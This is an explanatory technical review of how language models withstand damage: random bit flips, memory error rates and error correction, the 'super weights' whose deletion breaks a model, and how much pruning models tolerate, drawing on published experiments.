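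The first stage of this sequence may not be caused by damage. At a flip rate of 10⁻¹², even a 32-bit copy of the largest model would have no flipped bits about three quarters of the time. Undamaged models of this size also get many AIME problems wrong, usually with fluent but faulty reasoning. Unless Wen and colleagues excluded those mistakes, the failures at the lowest rates are mostly the models' ordinary errors. The later change to nonsense tokens is much better evidence of damage.

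Code failed more abruptly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, most failures came from faulty logic at bit-flip rates up to 10⁻⁹. Above that rate, all the failed answers were nonsense tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the strict rules of programming languages, which allow less flexibility than mathematical reasoning. Strict rules can explain why a small error ruins a program, but not why the model starts to write nonsense. The two tests also used different models, which could account for some of the contrast.

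The paper does not state which number format the models used. Its description of the software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers as an example, and the step that flips the bits works on 32-bit integers, so float32 seems most likely. Whether the models used float32 or bfloat16 matters little here, because at a given flip rate the top exponent bit flips in the same number of parameters on average. In float16, the same flips would create much smaller errors.

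When Wen and colleagues damaged one part of the mathematics models at a time, attention and the feed-forward blocks were the most sensitive. With damage to either, the models' errors changed from faulty reasoning to nonsense at flip rates between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸. The final output matrix was less sensitive, and the table of token vectors was the least. The feed-forward blocks hold most of the weights, so they received the most flips at any given rate. Flips in the table do less harm partly because each one matters only if the text contains the token whose vector it changed.

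The transition between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸ fits the rule of thumb, which puts the start of failure at about 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a model with 8 billion weights. Ko and colleagues found a similar threshold in bfloat16 models. They ran 100 trials at each rate on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions. Llama-3.1-8B was noticeably worse at 10⁻¹⁰, and every trial was near the 25% guessing level by 10⁻⁹. Llama-3.2-1B did slightly better, but most of its trials had also collapsed by 10⁻⁹.

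These thresholds are less informative about weights than they appear, because Ko and colleagues also flipped bits in activations. They count about 156 billion activations and a billion weights in the tests of the smaller model, so more than 99% of the flips hit activations. The paper doesn't report the effect of the weight flips separately.

Their tests of single bit positions confirm how much the top exponent bit matters. When they flipped only that bit in Llama-3.2-1B, at a rate of 10⁻¹¹, there were about 1.5 flips per trial on average, and the model's performance fell almost to guessing in 10 of 100 trials. At 10⁻¹², the average was 0.15 flips per trial, and the model collapsed in one trial of 100. Both results imply that about one in 15 such flips breaks the model. Flips in sign and mantissa bits had no significant effect until the rate reached 10⁻⁵.

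Ko and colleagues also argue that language models are more fragile than image classifiers. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, kept its accuracy at flip rates up to 10⁻⁹ and failed in most trials only at 10⁻⁷. They suspect that attention and the residual stream spread errors in language models. But ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 300 times as many weight flips at the same rate. Size alone could explain much of the gap, and a fairer comparison would give both models the same number of flips.

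### Why whole-number weights survive more flips

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested int8 weights at a bit-flip rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about two million times the rate at which the rule of thumb predicts trouble for an 8-billion-weight floating-point model. They counted a trial as a failure if perplexity on ordinary text exceeded 100. OPT-125M, a small Meta model, failed in 26 of 500 trials. Its perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials but reached 6,442 in the worst.

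Larger models usually survived too. In 1,000 trials per model, the failure rate was 0.1% for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, 0.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 3.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Each damaged copy of Llama-2-7B had about 15.5 million flipped bits. The perplexity threshold of 100 is lenient, because a model whose perplexity rose from 6 to 50 would be much worse but still count as surviving.

Treating the flips as noise shows why most trials did so little harm. Flipping the lowest bit of an int8 weight changes it by 1 step, the next by 2 steps, and so on up to 128. If each bit flips with probability p, the mean square change in a weight is

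p × (1² + 2² + 4² + … + 128²) = 21,845p

At p = 3 × 10⁻⁴, the mean squared change is 6.6, so the typical (RMS) change is about 2.6 steps. Liu and Chen give each row of weights its own scale, with the largest weight at about 127 steps. In a row of 4,096 weights with a bell-shaped distribution, the largest is nearly four times the typical size, so a typical weight is about 33 steps. The flips therefore add noise of about 8% of a typical weight's size, close to the level at which 7-billion-parameter models keep most of their scores.

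The same calculation gives noise of about 25% at an error rate of 0.3% and about 45% at 1%, so int8 models should fail somewhere below 1%. *SANAI* (2026) provides an upper limit consistent with this, because unprotected int8 language models answered at chance level at 1%, the lowest rate it tested.

The noise estimate doesn't explain the rare collapses at 3 × 10⁻⁴. Liu and Chen searched some of the failed OPT-125M trials for the flips responsible and found single flips that made the model collapse on their own. In the cases they traced, the damaged weights all multiplied the same input, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip in one of those weights therefore caused an error at least 30 times as large as the same flip would elsewhere.

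In a further experiment, Liu and Chen spread each very large input over many positions, much as the Hadamard transform does in quantization, and changed the weights to match. They repeated the 1,000 trials on each of the four larger models at the same error rate. No trial failed, and the highest perplexity for Llama-2-7B fell from 934 to 6.36. The original models' few collapses therefore seem to come from a small number of unusually large inputs.

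These results cover only the int8 weights. Liu and Chen did not damage the scale factors, the table of token vectors or the output matrix. Each scale factor is a 32-bit floating-point number that multiplies a full row of weights, and Llama-2-7B has about 1.36 million such rows. At a flip rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 400 scale factors would have their top exponent bit flipped, and each of those flips would multiply a row by 2¹²⁸. The token table and output matrix together contain about 260 million weights, and if these were in bfloat16, tens of thousands would become enormous. An int8 model would need much better protection for these three parts than for its int8 weights.

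Simple formats have the same advantage in other networks. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) compared formats from 32-bit floating point down to a single bit in small networks for tasks such as recognizing spoken keywords. Networks with 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point weights dropped to random accuracy at a bit-flip rate of about 10⁻⁵, while those with one-bit weights remained usable up to about 10⁻³. The simpler formats were sometimes slightly less accurate before any bits flipped.

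The same trade-off appears when only part of a language model uses whole numbers. Huang and colleagues ran Phi's down-projections in int8 and left everything else in float16. This lowered the ARC score from 85.20% to 84.39% when there were no errors, but raised it from 81.76% to 83.01% when there was one activation error per question. The change would raise the average score only if errors affected more than about 40% of questions, and errors are far rarer than that on current hardware.

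### How often real memory flips bits

In the experiments, the error rate is the share of bits flipped. Field studies count errors per device over time, so converting between the two depends on how long errors accumulate before someone reloads the weights. Reported rates also vary greatly between kinds of memory. Ko and colleagues cite a study of 100,000 servers that found an average of 0.07 errors per device per month in DDR4, an ordinary type of server memory. Another study found 35 per month in HBM2, the stacked memory used in many AI chips. Ko and colleagues note that the systems differed and that a single permanent fault can produce many recorded errors.

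Most of these errors never reach the model because the hardware stores extra bits that let it correct them. A common code adds 16 check bits to every 256 bits of data. It corrects any single flip in the resulting 272-bit block and detects any two.

If flips were independent, this would protect a model almost completely at the rates in the experiments. An 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format fills 500 million blocks, and each block contains 36,856 possible pairs of bits. The expected number of blocks with two flips is about 500 million × 36,856 × p², where p is the error rate before correction. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, the memory would contain well over 100 flips, but only about one copy of the model in 54,000 would have a block that the code can't correct. At 10⁻⁶, about 18 blocks would have errors that the hardware could detect but not correct.

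Real faults often affect neighbouring bits together, which makes correction less effective. In HBM3, a newer generation of stacked memory, one failed component can corrupt 32 bits in a block. Ko and colleagues calculate that the common code detects about 99.6% of errors with more than two flips, while the other 0.4% would pass as correct data. When they simulated a realistic mixture of isolated and clustered faults without protection, Llama-3.1-8B again lost accuracy sharply at around 10⁻¹⁰, and the results varied more between trials.

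When hardware detects an error that it can't correct, it usually stops the program. Ko and colleagues report that Meta lost 72 training sessions in 54 days to such errors in HBM3 memory while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. That is one every 18 hours across the cluster, or about one every 34 years per GPU. A company running a model on a few GPUs should rarely see one.

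Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from 855 days of records on a system with 1,168 GPUs. The hardware corrected single-bit errors without logging them, and double-bit errors were rare. The average time between errors was more than 30 times as long for memory as for the rest of the GPU hardware. When a double-bit error did occur, recovery mechanisms such as replacing a faulty row of memory with a spare limited its effect on running programs about 70% of the time. However, one memory error that the hardware failed to contain persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

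Errors in calculations are harder to catch than errors in memory, because they can produce a wrong number with valid check bits. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's estimate that such silent errors caused six of the interruptions in the same 54 days, and Google's estimate that one occurred every week or two during the training of its Gemini models. A silent error during training can become part of the weights that the developer saves, unlike one in a finished model.

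Experiments that flip a single bit may also imitate these calculation errors poorly. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million computing hours to simulate faults in the circuits of a commercial GPU. Besides flipped bits, the faults produced infinities, zeros and results that were not valid numbers. Most of the bit-flip errors involved more than one bit.

Weights can also change while they sit in a file. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) describes a 2007 study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which found 128 MB of permanently corrupted data after writing about 97 petabytes. The study recorded 500 errors. If these account for all the corrupted data, each affected about 256 KB, and only about one 16 GB model file in 12,000 would contain any damage. Spread evenly, the same corruption would put about 19 bad bytes in every such file, easily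 enough to ruin a floating-point model. Comparing a damaged file's checksum with the original's would almost certainly reveal the corruption.

Random flips are a more serious threat when hardware has weaker protection or runs outside normal conditions. Wen and colleagues cite error rates of 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for the fast memory inside AI chips at normal voltage, and 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ when engineers lower the voltage to save energy. If all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter floating-point model were exposed to the 10⁻⁷ rate, about 800 would have a flipped top exponent bit. The same rate would change int8 weights by the equivalent of only about 0.1% noise, so the number format matters far more in such hardware than in an ordinary data centre.

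## Why can the loss of one weight break a model?

Deleting a single weight can break a model if that weight creates a value that all the later layers depend on. Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has such a weight in an early down-projection and writes gibberish without it. The weight produces a massive activation, an internal value thousands of times larger than its neighbours that stays almost the same whatever the text. Attention in the following layers uses this value as a fixed reference point.

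Yu and colleagues traced the massive activation to this super weight. In published tests, deleting super weights found this way has made the model collapse every time. But those tests cover few models, and Google's Gemma-2 family does not seem to have this weakness.

### From outlier weights to super weights

An early sign that a few weights could matter far more than the rest came from BERT, an older Google model for analysing text. According to Yu and colleagues, Kovaleva and others reported in 2021 that unusually large weights appear early in training and cause spikes at fixed positions in the output vectors. Disabling them made the model's predictions and its scores on other tasks significantly worse.

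Researchers later found critical weights in the normalization steps of models that generate text. After rescaling a vector, these steps multiply each entry by a learned weight. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which setting such outlier weights to zero caused a catastrophic drop in performance in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B. The critical weight in LLaMA2-13B multiplies a vector entry that also holds a massive activation.

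Sun, Chen and colleagues call a value in the residual stream a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processed short sentences, each layer's output contained about 40,000 values, of which at most four were massive. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The massive values always appeared in the same two entries of a token's vector. They belonged to the first token and to the first full stop or line break, if there was one.

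To test whether the model needs these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero only in the layer where they first appear. LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, below the 40% or so expected from guessing. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did not lower accuracy. Replacing the massive values with their averages over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94%, which suggests that the model needs them even though they carry almost no information about the text.

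Yu and colleagues then traced massive activations to individual weights. They ran a single prompt through a model and looked for an early down-projection with one extremely large input and one extremely large output. The weight that connects the two is the super weight. They deleted it and repeated the search until the massive activations were mostly gone. Most of the models had three or fewer super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. Yu and colleagues write that super weights always lie in an early layer, but they list one well past the middle of OLMo-7B.

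### Deleting one weight and deleting 7,000

Yu and colleagues compared removing Llama-7B's super weight with removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight. The average in the table covers seven tests, including LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | LAMBADA | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
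|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
| Super weight deleted | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| Super weight deleted, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

A perplexity of 5.67 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 18%. Losing the weight raised the perplexity to 1,211, which means a typical probability below 0.1%. The damaged model still did slightly better than guessing, although Yu and colleagues describe its accuracy as equal to guessing. Guessing would average about 29% on these tests, and the model lost roughly five sixths of its score above that level. In one test it still chose the right option in 39% of the science questions, where guessing would give 25%, but it could no longer supply a missing word.

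The comparison shows that a weight's size doesn't make it critical. Deleting 7,000 large weights lowered accuracy by less than a point, although it raised perplexity by 7%, which is a lot for removing about one weight in a million.

Further training doesn't seem to move super weights. Yu and colleagues found them at the same positions in Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B as in the versions of those models later trained to follow instructions.

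### How one weight affects every later layer

The process begins in a feed-forward block. For the first token of a text, the gate-projection and the up-projection both produce an unusually large value at the same position in their output vectors. If these values are 20 and 25, their product is 500 (the nonlinear function barely changes a large positive gate value). For an ordinary token, both might be 0.5, with a product of only 0.25.

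The down-projection then multiplies this product by its weights. A typical weight of 0.02 would turn 500 into 10, but a super weight of 0.8 turns it into 400. For the ordinary token, the same super weight contributes just 0.2. A massive activation requires both a large product and a large weight at the matching position, so most large weights don't create one. Other weights can also contribute. In Llama-7B, deleting the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%.

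The massive value then stays in the residual stream for most of the remaining layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tracked such values through seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, one or two early blocks added the massive values. The middle blocks typically added 100 to 1,000 times less to the same entries, so the values hardly changed. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancelled them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

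Normalization makes the first token's vector almost the same in every text. The four massive values that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. These seem to form two pairs, one for each affected token, because the larger value in each pair is about 1.7 times the smaller. A vector of 4,096 entries that contains 2,622 and 1,547, with the others around 0.2, has an RMS of about 48. Dividing by this leaves one entry of 55, another of 33 and the rest around 0.004. This almost erases the token's original meaning, so every later layer receives nearly the same input for it.

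This constant input gives the token a constant key, which attracts most of the attention. The proportions in which attention mixes the values must add up to one, even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. Suppose a token's query has a match score of 1 with the first token and −4 with each of 50 others. The standard formula raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives the first token 75% of the attention and the others 25%. If the first token lost its massive activation and its score also fell to −4, the others would share 98%, so nearly four times as much of their content would enter the mixture.

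Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that the first token in Llama-3.2-1B received 89% of the attention on average in the block after the massive activation appears. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B add nearly the same vector to every token's attention output, so they act as a constant term.

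Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models use the first token because it is the only one that every other token can attend to. They suggest that models use full stops and line breaks because overwriting them loses little meaning. These reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them.

Deleting the super weight changes the constant term in many layers for every token. The resulting error is large and recurs across them, so it doesn't average out the way errors from ordinary noise do.

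Without its super weight, a model is more likely to output common words and punctuation. Across 500 LAMBADA passages, deleting the super weight in Llama-7B roughly doubled the probability of "the" and made full stops five times as likely and commas ten times as likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%.

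Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights hold down the probability of common words. But the rise in that probability when a super weight is removed could also be a side effect of the damage. A model that can no longer use the context does best by guessing words that are frequent everywhere, so many kinds of severe damage would make common words more likely. Comparing a model that has lost a super weight with one damaged equally badly in another way would help to separate the two explanations.

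### Does the massive activation explain all the damage?

Yu and colleagues tested this by deleting Llama-7B's super weight and then restoring the massive activation to its original value where it first appears. They report that average accuracy rose from 35.14% to 49.94%, regaining about 42% of the lost accuracy. They conclude that the massive activation explains only part of the super weight's importance.

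The 42% figure may be too high. The restored model's scores on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, match the original model's to two decimal places, but its scores on the other five are far below the original's. An exact match on both tests is unlikely, so these two scores may be copying errors. On the other five tests, the model recovered about 31% of the loss.

Perplexity recovered even less. Restoring the massive activation lowered it from 1,211 to 721, which reversed only about a tenth of the increase in average loss per token.

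This seems to conflict with the experiment on LLaMA2-7B, in which removing the massive activations was enough to break the model. The two results could both hold if the super weight also matters for ordinary tokens. It multiplies the same position for every token, so deleting it slightly changes their vectors too. The restoration may also have been incomplete, since Yu and colleagues describe it as affecting a single value. LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at two tokens, and if Llama-7B does too, restoring only one would leave part of the constant term missing.

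### What sets off the massive activation?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the size of massive activations by a squaring effect in the feed-forward block. If the gate-projection and the up-projection respond to nearly the same pattern in the input, multiplying their outputs amounts to squaring one number. For the affected entries of the vector, the block's output is then approximately

output ≈ λ × (s · h)²

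Here h is the token's normalized vector, s is the pattern, and s · h measures how closely they match. The factor λ depends on the weights and is very large for a few entries. Doubling s · h quadruples the output. Because nearly the same pattern activates all the affected entries, they become massive together and in a fixed ratio.

The derivation assumes that the nonlinear function in the gate leaves its inputs almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues checked this in six models and found it approximately true only in LLaMA2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gate values before and after the function had a cosine similarity of 0.23, where 1 would mean that their relative sizes had stayed the same. But the squaring only requires the assumption to hold for the large positive values that produce the massive activation, and the function leaves those almost unchanged.

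Mao and colleagues propose a simpler trigger, a single entry in the feed-forward block's input vector. In one Llama-3.2-1B example, this entry was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. To test whether the entry causes the massive activation, they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest number in each to the trigger position. This produced massive activations in the output, while moving the largest number to other positions did not.

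They also show mathematically that when the trigger entry x is large enough, the output grows with x² and follows a pattern set by a few columns of the down-projection. In Llama-3.2-1B, one column sets almost the entire pattern. In the other five models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, two or three columns set it together.

However, an experiment suggests that the trigger entry isn't the only cause of the attention sink. Mao and colleagues set the entry to different values for the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next block. The share stayed near 89% for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, which should have removed the sink if the entry alone caused it. The share fell only when they made the entry strongly negative, to about 46% at −7.5 and below. Presumably, other entries can maintain the sink, and a strongly negative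 value counteracts them.

### Damage to the weights that feed it

A massive activation also depends on the gate-projection and up-projection weights that create the large product. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) identified the positions with the largest products in one early layer and deleted the rows of weights that compute them. For the top five positions in Llama-3-8B, this meant deleting 40,960 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. The paper also tested the reverse, keeping only these rows and deleting all the others in the same two matrices.

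| Model | Average accuracy, unchanged | Top five positions deleted | Only the top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, 8-bit | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

Guessing would average about 40% on these five tests, so the deletion reduced all three models to chance. Greater size does not protect a model, even though the deleted rows make up a smaller share of its weights. In the 405-billion-parameter model, that share was about 0.00004%.

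Oh and colleagues infer from the second experiment that training concentrates on these weights. The result supports the narrower conclusion that this one feed-forward block mainly serves to create the massive activation. The other 31 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers remained intact.

The positions agree with those of Yu and colleagues. Both papers list LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, and in all four models the position with the largest product is one whose output a super weight multiplies. Since both groups searched for extreme activations, the agreement shows that the search is reproducible. The evidence that the weights matter comes from deleting them.

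### Why noise does less harm than deletion

Models survive noise in all their weights, including the super weights, because noise changes a super weight by only a small proportion. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that the largest weights in OLMo-1B reach about 0.83. Absolute noise of 0.003 would typically change a weight of that size by 0.4%. Even relative noise of 15% would typically leave most of the weight's value intact, whereas deletion removes all of it.

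Normalization reduces the effect of even a 15% change in a super weight. If noise makes the weight 15% larger, and the weight supplies three quarters of a massive activation, as in Llama-7B, the activation grows by about 11%. With the values from LLaMA2-7B, it would rise from 2,622 to about 2,917 while the other massive value stayed at 1,547. After normalization, the first entry would rise only from 55.1 to 56.5, and the second would fall from 32.5 to 30.0.

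Deletion changes the balance between the two entries much more. If the larger value fell by 75% and the other didn't change, the normalized entries would be 25 and 59. The vector would point in a very different direction, and so would the keys and values that later layers compute from it. If both massive values shrank by the same proportion, normalization would cancel almost all of the change. This may be why natural variation does no harm. Across 100 texts, each massive value in LLaMA2-7B had a standard deviation of 5.5% of its average, as one would expect if they rise and fall together.

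Yu and colleagues found that multiplying a super weight by somewhat more than 1 slightly raised accuracy. This suggests that the weight has to be large but doesn't need an exact value.

A bit flip can act like a deletion. Flipping the second exponent bit of a float16 weight of 0.83 divides it by 256, which leaves about 0.003. Shrinking nearly any other weight to almost zero would have no noticeable effect. A random flip is very unlikely to hit that bit of that weight, but if it did, the model could break even though none of its weights is enormous.

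Weight changes made by training can do harm at sizes where random noise would not. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them. The model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.65% to around the 25% expected from guessing. The trained weights changed by 8% on average, and some by as much as 31%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64.18%, in a single run. Because the changes to the largest weights were not in random directions, they are not comparable to random noise of 8%, but they show that a model can depend far more on a few weights than on others in the same layers.

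### Do other models have super weights?

Subramanian and colleagues ran the largest replication so far, on ten models. In five, they deleted weights at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In the other five, they deleted the two largest weights they found in the down-projections.

| Model | How the weights were chosen | Weights deleted | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
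| OLMo-1B | published positions | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | published positions | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | published positions | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | published positions | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | published positions | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | size | 2 | 8.9 → 8.9 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
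| Llama-3.2-3B | size | 2 | 9.5 → 9.5 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | size | 2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | size | 2 | 12.2 → 12.2 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | size | 2 | 24.1 → 24.0 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The first five results show that deleting a handful of weights can break a model. Only the Mistral-7B test shows that losing one weight can be enough, because the others deleted two to six at once. Perplexity can become infinite when the computed probability of a single correct token is zero, so the two models with infinite perplexity were not necessarily damaged more than the others.

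OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can still pick the right answer from four fixed choices after damage that ruins the text it generates. If the damage makes all four answers much less likely by a similar factor, their order stays the same. The replication also deleted only two of the four super weights originally listed for OLMo-7B.

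The other five results are much weaker evidence. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the weakness doesn't occur in all language models, but in these models they chose which weights to test by size, which is a poor way to find super weights. Llama-7B has a super weight, yet deleting its 7,000 largest other weights barely harmed it, so deleting only the two largest weights in another model could easily miss a super weight. They acknowledge that a large weight need not be critical and that tracing activations may find positions their search missed.

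Evidence from other papers suggests that it missed some super weights. Mao and colleagues found that a few columns of an early down-projection produce massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which makes the weights in those columns the obvious candidates. In Llama-3.2-1B, a single column accounts for nearly all of the effect, so deleting one large weight in it might well break the model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, three columns contribute to the effect, so the model might survive the loss of any one weight.

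The evidence is stronger for Llama-3.1-8B. Mao and colleagues studied a model that DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B further, and found two dominant columns. These match the two highest-ranked positions that Oh and colleagues list for Llama-3-8B, in the same layer. Llama-3-8B collapsed when Subramanian and colleagues deleted three of its weights. Unless DeepSeek's training created the match, Llama-3.1-8B very probably has the same critical weights as Llama-3-8B.

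A direct test would take little compute, because tracing activations needs only one prompt per model. Subramanian and colleagues had already run this kind of search on OLMo-1B. The same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 passages they used, so the spikes are a stable property of the model. But a spike is not proof that a weight is critical. Deleting just two weights was enough to break OLMo-1B, and the paper doesn't report what happens when only the others are deleted.

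### Models without the weakness

Gemma-2 is the best candidate for a model family with no super weights. Oh and colleagues found that it lost almost no accuracy when they deleted the rows with the largest products, even when they deleted many. Removing the whole gate-projection and up-projection in that layer made no noticeable difference either. The replication therefore probably found no effect on Gemma-2-9B-it because of the model as well as the search method.

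The likely reason is that Gemma-2 normalizes the output of each attention and feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream. Normalization fixes a vector's overall size, so no entry can exceed the square root of the number of entries. For Gemma-2-9B, whose vectors have 3,584 entries, that limit is about 60 before the model multiplies each entry by a learned weight. This makes it harder for one block to add an enormous value.

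Gemma-2 can still have massive activations, which Oh and colleagues observed when the text began with the special token that marks its start. But large values in Gemma-2 build up over many layers and then decline, whereas in Llama they appear suddenly in one layer. Because many layers contribute in Gemma-2, a single weight is unlikely to supply most of the value. Massive activations alone are therefore not enough to make a model fragile.

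Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, also withstood the deletion of these rows, although Phi-3-mini collapsed when Subramanian and colleagues deleted six weights. Oh and colleagues suggest that dropout explains the difference. Dropout sets random values to zero during training so the model can't rely heavily on any one of them. Microsoft trained the medium model on more text, which would have given dropout more time to have this effect, but it has not published the details needed to check this explanation.

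Developers can also prevent massive activations by giving attention another source for its constant term. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra key and value in every attention head that belonged to no token. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 but had no massive activations. Massive activations remained when the model instead had an extra token at the start of every text, which others had proposed as a place for the surplus attention.

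Sun, Canziani and colleagues likewise report that changing the normalization can suppress massive activations while leaving attention sinks in place. They could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. Massive activations therefore seem to be a by-product of common designs, not something language models need. Neither paper tests whether these altered models survive the loss of any single weight. The altered models would probably be less fragile, but super weights may do more than create massive activations, so this needs a direct test.

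Fine-tuning can reduce the dependence in an existing model. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with DoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. In a second version of this training, they began each step by temporarily deleting a random share of the weights that feed the massive activation. The share fell gradually from 80% to zero, so the finished model had all its original weights.

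They then deleted the rows for the top three positions in both versions. Average accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.3% in the ordinary version, but only from 76.4% to 72.7% in the specially trained one. The technique worked much less well with LoRA, a similar fine-tuning method, and the damaged Llama-3-8B reached only 47.7%. With Mistral-7B, the technique raised accuracy after the deletion from about 56% to 67% with LoRA and 73% with DoRA.

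## How many weights, layers or experts can be deleted?

A language model can lose up to half of its weights, or a fifth to a half of its layers, and keep many of its abilities if engineers choose carefully what to delete. Random deletion does far more harm. Judging by the noise experiments, deleting 1–4% of the weights at random would make a model clearly worse, and deleting 6–9% would leave it unable to write working programs.

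### Random weights and small weights

Deleting a weight changes it by its full value. Deleting a random share f of the weights produces a mean squared change of f times the mean squared weight, so the RMS change is √f times the RMS weight. By this measure, deleting 1% of the weights is like adding noise whose RMS is 10% of the RMS weight, and deleting 9% is like adding 30% noise.

Deleting the smallest weights causes a much smaller error. If the weights follow a bell curve, half of them lie within 0.67 standard deviations of zero, and that half contributes only 7% of the sum of squares. Deleting that half gives an error of √0.07, or about 27%.

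| Share of weights deleted | Error, random weights | Error, smallest weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 32% | 2% |
| 30% | 55% | 12% |
| 50% | 71% | 27% |
| 60% | 77% | 36% |

These figures are estimates because real weights don't follow a bell curve exactly. Random deletion also shrinks every output by a share f on average, and this part of the error doesn't cancel out when a matrix adds up thousands of terms. We have little direct evidence for checking the middle column, because pruning papers usually compare their methods with deleting the smallest weights rather than random ones.

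The last column fits the published results fairly well. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh deleted the smallest weights of OPT-175B, a Meta model with 175 billion parameters. The model kept its accuracy until they had deleted 10% of its weights and collapsed completely beyond 30%. LLaMA-7B tolerated more deletion, with its perplexity rising from 5.68 to 17.29 at 50% deleted and to about 600 at 60%, according to *Pruner-Zero* (2024).

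### Choosing weights by what they contribute

A small weight can matter if its input is large. A weight of 0.01 with a typical input of 50 contributes 0.5 to the output, ten times as much as a weight of 0.05 with an input of 1, but deleting the smallest weights first would remove it. Wanda, a method introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), runs sample texts through the model and multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input. It then deletes the weights with the lowest products in each row of the weight matrix.

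Frantar and Alistarh's method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the weights that remain. If two inputs are always equal and their weights are 0.03 and 0.05, deleting the first and raising the second to 0.08 leaves the output unchanged. In general, the squared error that remains after the best adjustment is

error from deleting weight m = wₘ² / [C⁻¹]ₘₘ

where C is a table of how strongly each pair of inputs rises and falls together. The entry [C⁻¹]ₘₘ is large when the other inputs almost determine input m, because the other weights can then take over its job. SparseGPT deletes the weights with the lowest errors.

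The table shows perplexity after deletion, without retraining. The LLaMA-7B results come from *Pruner-Zero* and the Wanda paper, and the OPT-125M results come from *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026).

| Model (intact perplexity) | Share deleted | Smallest weights | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (5.68) | 50% | 17.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 60% | about 600 | 10.7 | 10.5 |
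| OPT-125M (27.6) | 50% | 200 | 39 | 37 |
| OPT-125M | 60% | 938 | 76 | 59 |
| OPT-125M | 70% | 3,855 | 344 | 234 |
| OPT-125M | 80% | 4,882 | 1,873 | 2,090 |

Wanda almost matches SparseGPT on LLaMA-7B without changing the remaining weights, so most of the improvement over deleting the smallest weights comes from better choices of which weights to delete, rather than from adjusting the rest to repair the damage. Neither method works when 80% of the weights are deleted. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* reports a perplexity of 80 for OPT-125M with 90% of its weights removed, but its method adapts the model as it prunes, so the result doesn't measure tolerance of damage.

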